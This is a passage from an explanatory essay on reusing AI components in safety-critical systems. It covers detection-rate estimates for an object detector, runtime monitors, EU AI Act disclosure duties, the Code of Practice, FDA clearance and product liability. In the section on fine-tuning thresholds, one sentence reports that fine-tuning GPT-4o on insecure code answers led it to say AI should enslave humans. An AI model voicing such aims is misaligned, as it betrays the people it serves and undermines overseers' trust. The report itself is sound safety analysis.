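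The researchers first simulated 5,000 cycles of operation in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true values. They then tested an object detector, YOLOv12, on a large collection of driving images. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
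| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall figure looks very certain, but detection is seriously weak in fog. Only 22 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, so the true detection rate there could be anywhere from about 8 to 45 per cent, even if the cases were independent. Even the top of that range is well below 65 per cent. *CUBICS* classes this as a situation where detection looks adequate but needs more testing, which seems much too generous.

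When the researchers combined the separate situations, they got the same overall estimate of 65 per cent, with about 21 times as much uncertainty. The estimate was bound to be the same, because they weighted the situations by their frequency in the same images. In a new project the weights would change. If a tenth of the people there appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, and the rest in clear daylight, the estimate would be:

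0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 25% = 61%

This is the same reweighting as in the earlier day-and-night example. It makes the method promising for reuse if local tests confirm that "fog" covers similar conditions in both places.

The method has several other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The number of situations grows very quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with four values each would give more than a million situations, most with no data. Old results count as much as new ones, so the estimate may be slow to reflect a decline. All misses count equally, although missing a nearby pedestrian is worse than missing a distant one. If the system misidentifies the situation, evidence from clear days can make the model look better in fog than it is. The estimate also leaves out situations that nobody listed.

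The experiments also covered only one component. In principle, a camera model's guarantee could support an assumption in the contract of the car's route-planning software, but the researchers leave combining components to future work. For now, an integrator can use *CUBICS* to find weaknesses in a model, but not to calculate the safety of a whole car.

### A monitor has assumptions too

One objection to monitors is that they are components too, with their own hidden assumptions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural-network detectors of unfamiliar inputs for this reason. Such a detector would need its own training, safety evidence and ODD. A second detector added to monitor the first would have the same problem.

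The usual reply is that a monitor can be much simpler than the model and can fail for different reasons. This is convincing for a rule that compares the aircraft's height with a limit. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify such rules, but not yet most neural networks. Salako and Zhao's calculations also favour simple software, because a long run of successful tests no longer undermines confidence in a program if an assessor has good reason to think it may contain no faults. The reply is much weaker for a monitor that uses the model's own internal values, as the test with heavy noise showed.

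A system with a simple monitor also needs a safe fallback for when the monitor rejects the model's output. Zheng and colleagues describe a design in which a verified controller takes over from the learned one. The landing aid can blank its display and leave the pilot to look out of the window. A car on a motorway has no equally easy fallback, and stopping at every false alarm would create a new hazard.

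The safety evidence for the monitor doesn't automatically carry over either. If engineers set the monitor's brightness limits using images from airport A, sunlight on the lake at airport B could trigger constant alarms. Widening the limits would stop the alarms but might also let through images the model can't handle.

Testing the monitor can take even longer than testing the model, because engineers can check whether it catches errors only when the model makes them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses no more than 10 per cent of errors, engineers need to see it catch about 30 independent errors without missing any. If the model fails once in 1,000 cases, collecting 30 errors would take about 30,000 cases. Engineers can create errors faster by adding fog or noise to images, as Dario and colleagues did, but a monitor that works on artificial fog may still fail on real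 fog.

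## Who must disclose the assumptions, and who answers when they fail?

An integrator often can't test a component's assumptions until the developer discloses them. The law has to specify what developers must tell the companies that build on their work, and who is responsible if the finished system hurts someone.

In the European Union, the disclosure rules are mostly in the AI Act of 2024. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says that the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the dates that matter most for reuse are:

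| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| What makers of general-purpose models must tell integrators | 2 August 2025 |
| New product liability rules | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Duties between developer and integrator, for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

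The Act leaves cars and aircraft almost entirely to their own regulators, and the Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. Those sectors' rules will eventually include the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and accuracy. But the Omnibus does not list the duties between developer and integrator among the provisions those rules must include. The duties of the runway-finding model's supplier would therefore depend on aviation rules and its contracts.

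### When a user becomes the provider

The Act calls the company that answers for an AI system its provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the consolidated text of that provision, another company becomes the provider if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

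A modification is substantial if it was not planned in the original assessment and either affects compliance with the AI Act or changes the system's purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer probably becomes the provider when its personnel department uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates.

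Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications or lower the score needed for the shortlist. Schnurr points out that the classification depends heavily on which changes the original assessment anticipated. A provider can therefore spare its customers some later work by choosing a broad assessment over a narrow one.

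None of the three triggers covers using a system in a new place for the same purpose. Suppose a European hospital bought a model like Epic's first sepsis model and used it, unmodified, to predict sepsis. The hospital would not become the provider, even if its patients were very different from those in the developer's tests. It would have to rely on the instructions for use, where the Act requires providers to state the accuracy they measured and any known circumstances that could affect it.

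The rules for older designs have a similar gap. A supplier that put a high-risk system on the market before the new rules apply can keep selling the same design without meeting them. If it sold a model to one private clinic in 2027, it could later sell the same model unchanged to hundreds of others, however different their patients were. The exemption ends only if the design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

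### What the original developer must hand over

When another company becomes the provider, the original developer has to help it. The 2024 text required "necessary information" and reasonable technical access. The Omnibus added a list of what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation good enough to assess compliance
- known limitations and failure modes
- technical access for testing and validation

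A developer that breaks this rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

The second item is of limited use because it covers only what is "known". The developers of the bear classifier did not know that it relied on snow, so they would have had nothing to declare. Access for testing is more useful here, because an integrator could try the classifier on bears in summer.

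A developer can also avoid the duty entirely by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that sells a writing assistant and never wanted it to screen job applicants. But a customer that ignores the statement becomes responsible for a high-risk system without any right to the documents it needs. I expect many general-purpose suppliers to include such a sentence in their terms, since it is easy to add.

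Under a separate rule, a company that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act does not set the terms of this agreement, but the Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, finds several cases that the rule does not fit well. An integrator may rent a model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's maker. An AI agent may call a search engine while running, so the search company may not know that it is supplying a high-risk system. If it doesn't know, no written agreement can specify what it will disclose.

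### General-purpose models

Makers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have their own disclosure duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* describes two sets of documents. The first, which regulators can request, covers how the maker trained and tested the model, with the results. The second is for integrators and must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and allow them to meet their own obligations.

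The Act's Annex XII lists what the documents for integrators must at least contain, including the tasks the model is meant for, the formats it accepts, how to connect it to other software, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include test results, so a maker could complete it without saying how often the model failed. The maker would then struggle, though, to show that it had explained the model's limitations.

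Makers of open-source models do not have to produce either set of documents unless the model is among the most advanced. However, the rule on written agreements exempts only open-source components other than general-purpose models. Read literally, it would require the maker of an open-source general-purpose model to have a written agreement with every company that downloads it for a high-risk system, which seems impractical.

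Fine-tuning rarely makes an integrator responsible for a general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by a law firm, discusses a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and its maker used 10²⁵ operations to train it. Fine-tuning it on 6,000 coding answers of 500 tokens each would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the threshold is nearly two million times higher. Yet fine-tuning on 6,000 insecure coding answers was enough to make GPT-4o say that AI should enslave humans. The threshold measures computation, which is a poor guide to how much of the old safety evidence still applies. If the finished system is high-risk, its provider still has to show that it complies.

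An integrator that does not get the documents can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened in July. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but the integrator has to identify itself. A small company may hesitate to report the supplier its product depends on.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for makers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and only "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, explicitly lets makers reuse evidence. They can skip some of the work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

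The reference model must meet three conditions. It must have been through the Code's full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must know enough about the model, which for another company's model means having its weights and all the information needed for a full assessment. There must also be no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

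The company then compares the new model with the reference, one risk at a time:

1. It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. It knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

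If all three hold, the company does not have to hire outside evaluators to test for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study it. If they hold for every risk, it can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. It still has to assess the risks itself. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

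These conditions could catch a changed use. Suppose a company takes a chat model that counts as safe and lets it control a web browser. Repeating the old chat tests would give the same scores because the weights are the same. But the Code requires tests to match the expected use, including any tools. With the browser attached, the model may well score higher on hacking tasks, and it would then fail the second condition. The first condition should also prompt someone to ask what harm a model could do with a browser that it could not do in a conversation.

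The conditions are much weaker if an integrator adds the browser. The model's maker must update its report when it has reason to believe that a material change in use has undermined its safety argument, but it may not hear about the change. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the safety argument would fail. Integrators need this list, but the maker sends it to the AI Office instead. The maker publishes a summary only when necessary to address the risks, and not at all for a model that is similarly safe or safer.

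The Code also has little bearing on ordinary failures. If a hospital started using a chat model to suggest drug doses, a dosing error would probably not count as a systemic risk, so the comparison would not cover it.

### Clearance and change plans for US medical devices

The FDA has used a similar comparison since 1976. It clears a new device if the device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

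The maker can rely on the FDA's earlier judgement that a device of this kind is acceptable for this use, so it can often avoid a new clinical trial. The predicate device's test results do not carry over, so a company with a new model for finding lung tumours on scans has to measure that model's accuracy.

The intended-use condition would catch an attempt to adapt the lung model for liver tumours. It would be less likely to catch a move from a specialist clinic to general screening if the stated use covered both, even though a far larger share of the alarms would be false in screening.

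Small differences can also add up, since a newly cleared device can become the predicate for the next. Suppose each new model detects 2 percentage points fewer tumours than its predicate, and each comparison is too small to reveal the difference. A detection rate that started at 90 per cent would fall to 80 per cent after five generations. The first predicate may never have had a thorough review, because devices on sale before May 1976 can legally serve as predicates. The Code of Practice has much the same weakness, with July 2025 as its cut-off. In 2011, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the clearance process, partly because equivalence to an older device does not show that either device is safe.

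Once a device is cleared, its maker normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for models that developers retrain often. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, explain how each will be made and tested, and assess their benefits and risks.

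The lung model's maker might plan to retrain it for each new scanner, and to release a version only if it finds at least 92 per cent of tumours in 500 new cases from that scanner. A version that passes needs no new clearance. The approval and the test method carry over, but the maker has to produce new results for each version. The law also limits drift between generations, because only the version the FDA reviewed can serve as a predicate, not versions released later under the plan.

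A plan covers one device, but a hospital may connect several. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one model rates patients' risk before surgery, and a ward alarm from another company uses that rating to set how closely it monitors them. The first company improves its model under an approved plan. Suppose the old version rated 200 of 1,000 patients as high-risk and the new one rates 140. If those 140 were all in the original group, the alarm now applies looser limits to 60 patients it would have monitored closely. The new ratings may be more accurate, but nobody has tested the alarm with them. Each company has followed the rules, but the alarm's assumption about its input has failed. The hospital would need notice of the update, and somebody would have to test the two models together before the update went live.

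### Who pays after an accident

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product. To claim compensation, injured people must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Agent Liability EU, a website about AI liability, notes that the original developer can be liable under the Directive even when another company has become the provider under the AI Act.

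Suppose the carmaker leaves out the independent brake check that the camera module relied on, the car brakes for no reason, and somebody is hurt. The injured person can claim from the carmaker, and also from the module's supplier if the module was defective and made the car defective. If both are liable, either may have to pay the full amount and then try to recover a share from the other.

Disclosing an assumption protects the supplier as well as the public. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the car's design or the carmaker's instructions to the supplier. The safety manual would be its best evidence, because there the supplier told the carmaker to provide the check. If the manual had left out the check, the supplier would be in a much weaker position, since courts consider a product's instructions when deciding whether it is defective.

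A supplier cannot avoid liability simply by saying that it did not know about an assumption. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence. The bear classifier's developers probably could not use it, because researchers already knew that models can rely on backgrounds, and a few summer photographs would have revealed the problem. The Directive therefore gives developers a financial reason to look for limitations beyond the known ones that the AI Act requires them to disclose.

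The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, so someone wrongly rejected by a recruitment model could not claim under it. It also excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the product.

### Secrecy and disclosure

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Collecting and labelling data is expensive, and a competitor could use the data to build the same product. A hospital that provided patient records for training may not have allowed the developer to pass them on. A detailed list of a model's failures could also help an attacker cause them.

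Schnurr adds that suppliers may refuse to sell to makers of high-risk systems if disclosure duties are uncertain or excessive, which could deprive patients of useful products. This is plausible for a supplier that earns little from hospitals. But Schnurr identifies no supplier that has withdrawn, and the project behind the paper received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would prefer narrow duties.

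An integrator cannot check a condition that the developer keeps secret. For example, Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input. Hospitals that did not know this had no reason to test whether the model's scores merely reflected doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis. An integrator also needs to know whether its own test images were in the training data.

The law does not clearly resolve the conflict. Article 25's protection for trade secrets covers two of its paragraphs but does not mention the paragraph on written agreements with suppliers, although the Act's introduction says that these agreements should not compromise suppliers' secrets. The Product Liability Directive is firmer, but it helps the injured person after an accident, which is too late for the integrator. Under the Directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with measures to protect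 its secrets, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because an integrator usually needs to know a component's limits, not how the developer built it. The largest horizontal bias that Ariane 4's software could accept was a single number, and disclosing it would not have revealed any code. The same approach works for many questions about trained models:

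| What the integrator needs to know | What the developer can disclose | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model depend on decisions that staff have already made? | Its inputs, and when each becomes available | How much weight it gives each input |
| Where does it fail? | Error rates and number of tests for each condition | The test images |
| Were our test images in its training data? | The result of a comparison by a third party | The training images |
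| Could somebody have planted a fault? | An inspector's findings | The data and the weights |

Error rates for each condition might still help an attacker, so a developer could reasonably give them only to integrators who sign a confidentiality agreement.

When material must stay secret, the parties can use an intermediary. Aviation suppliers can place source code in escrow. The FDA accepts master files, which let a component supplier send confidential data directly to the agency and authorise a device maker to refer to it. The device maker can then rely on evidence it never sees. This works well for the ingredients of a plastic but less well for a trained model, because the device maker needs to know which conditions the model's evidence depends on.

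Under the Code of Practice, independent evaluators may get access to a model's internal calculations and to a version with few safeguards, if they agree to protect confidential information. Researchers who study a model after its release can publish their findings, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. An integrator could ask for similar access in its purchase contract, though a small buyer may not have enough bargaining power to get it.

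An inspector who knows only the model can still miss the problem. An inspector of Epic's model would have found antibiotic orders among its inputs, but only the hospital could say how early its doctors usually ordered antibiotics. The integrator should therefore help write the inspector's questions and supply some of its own data for the tests.
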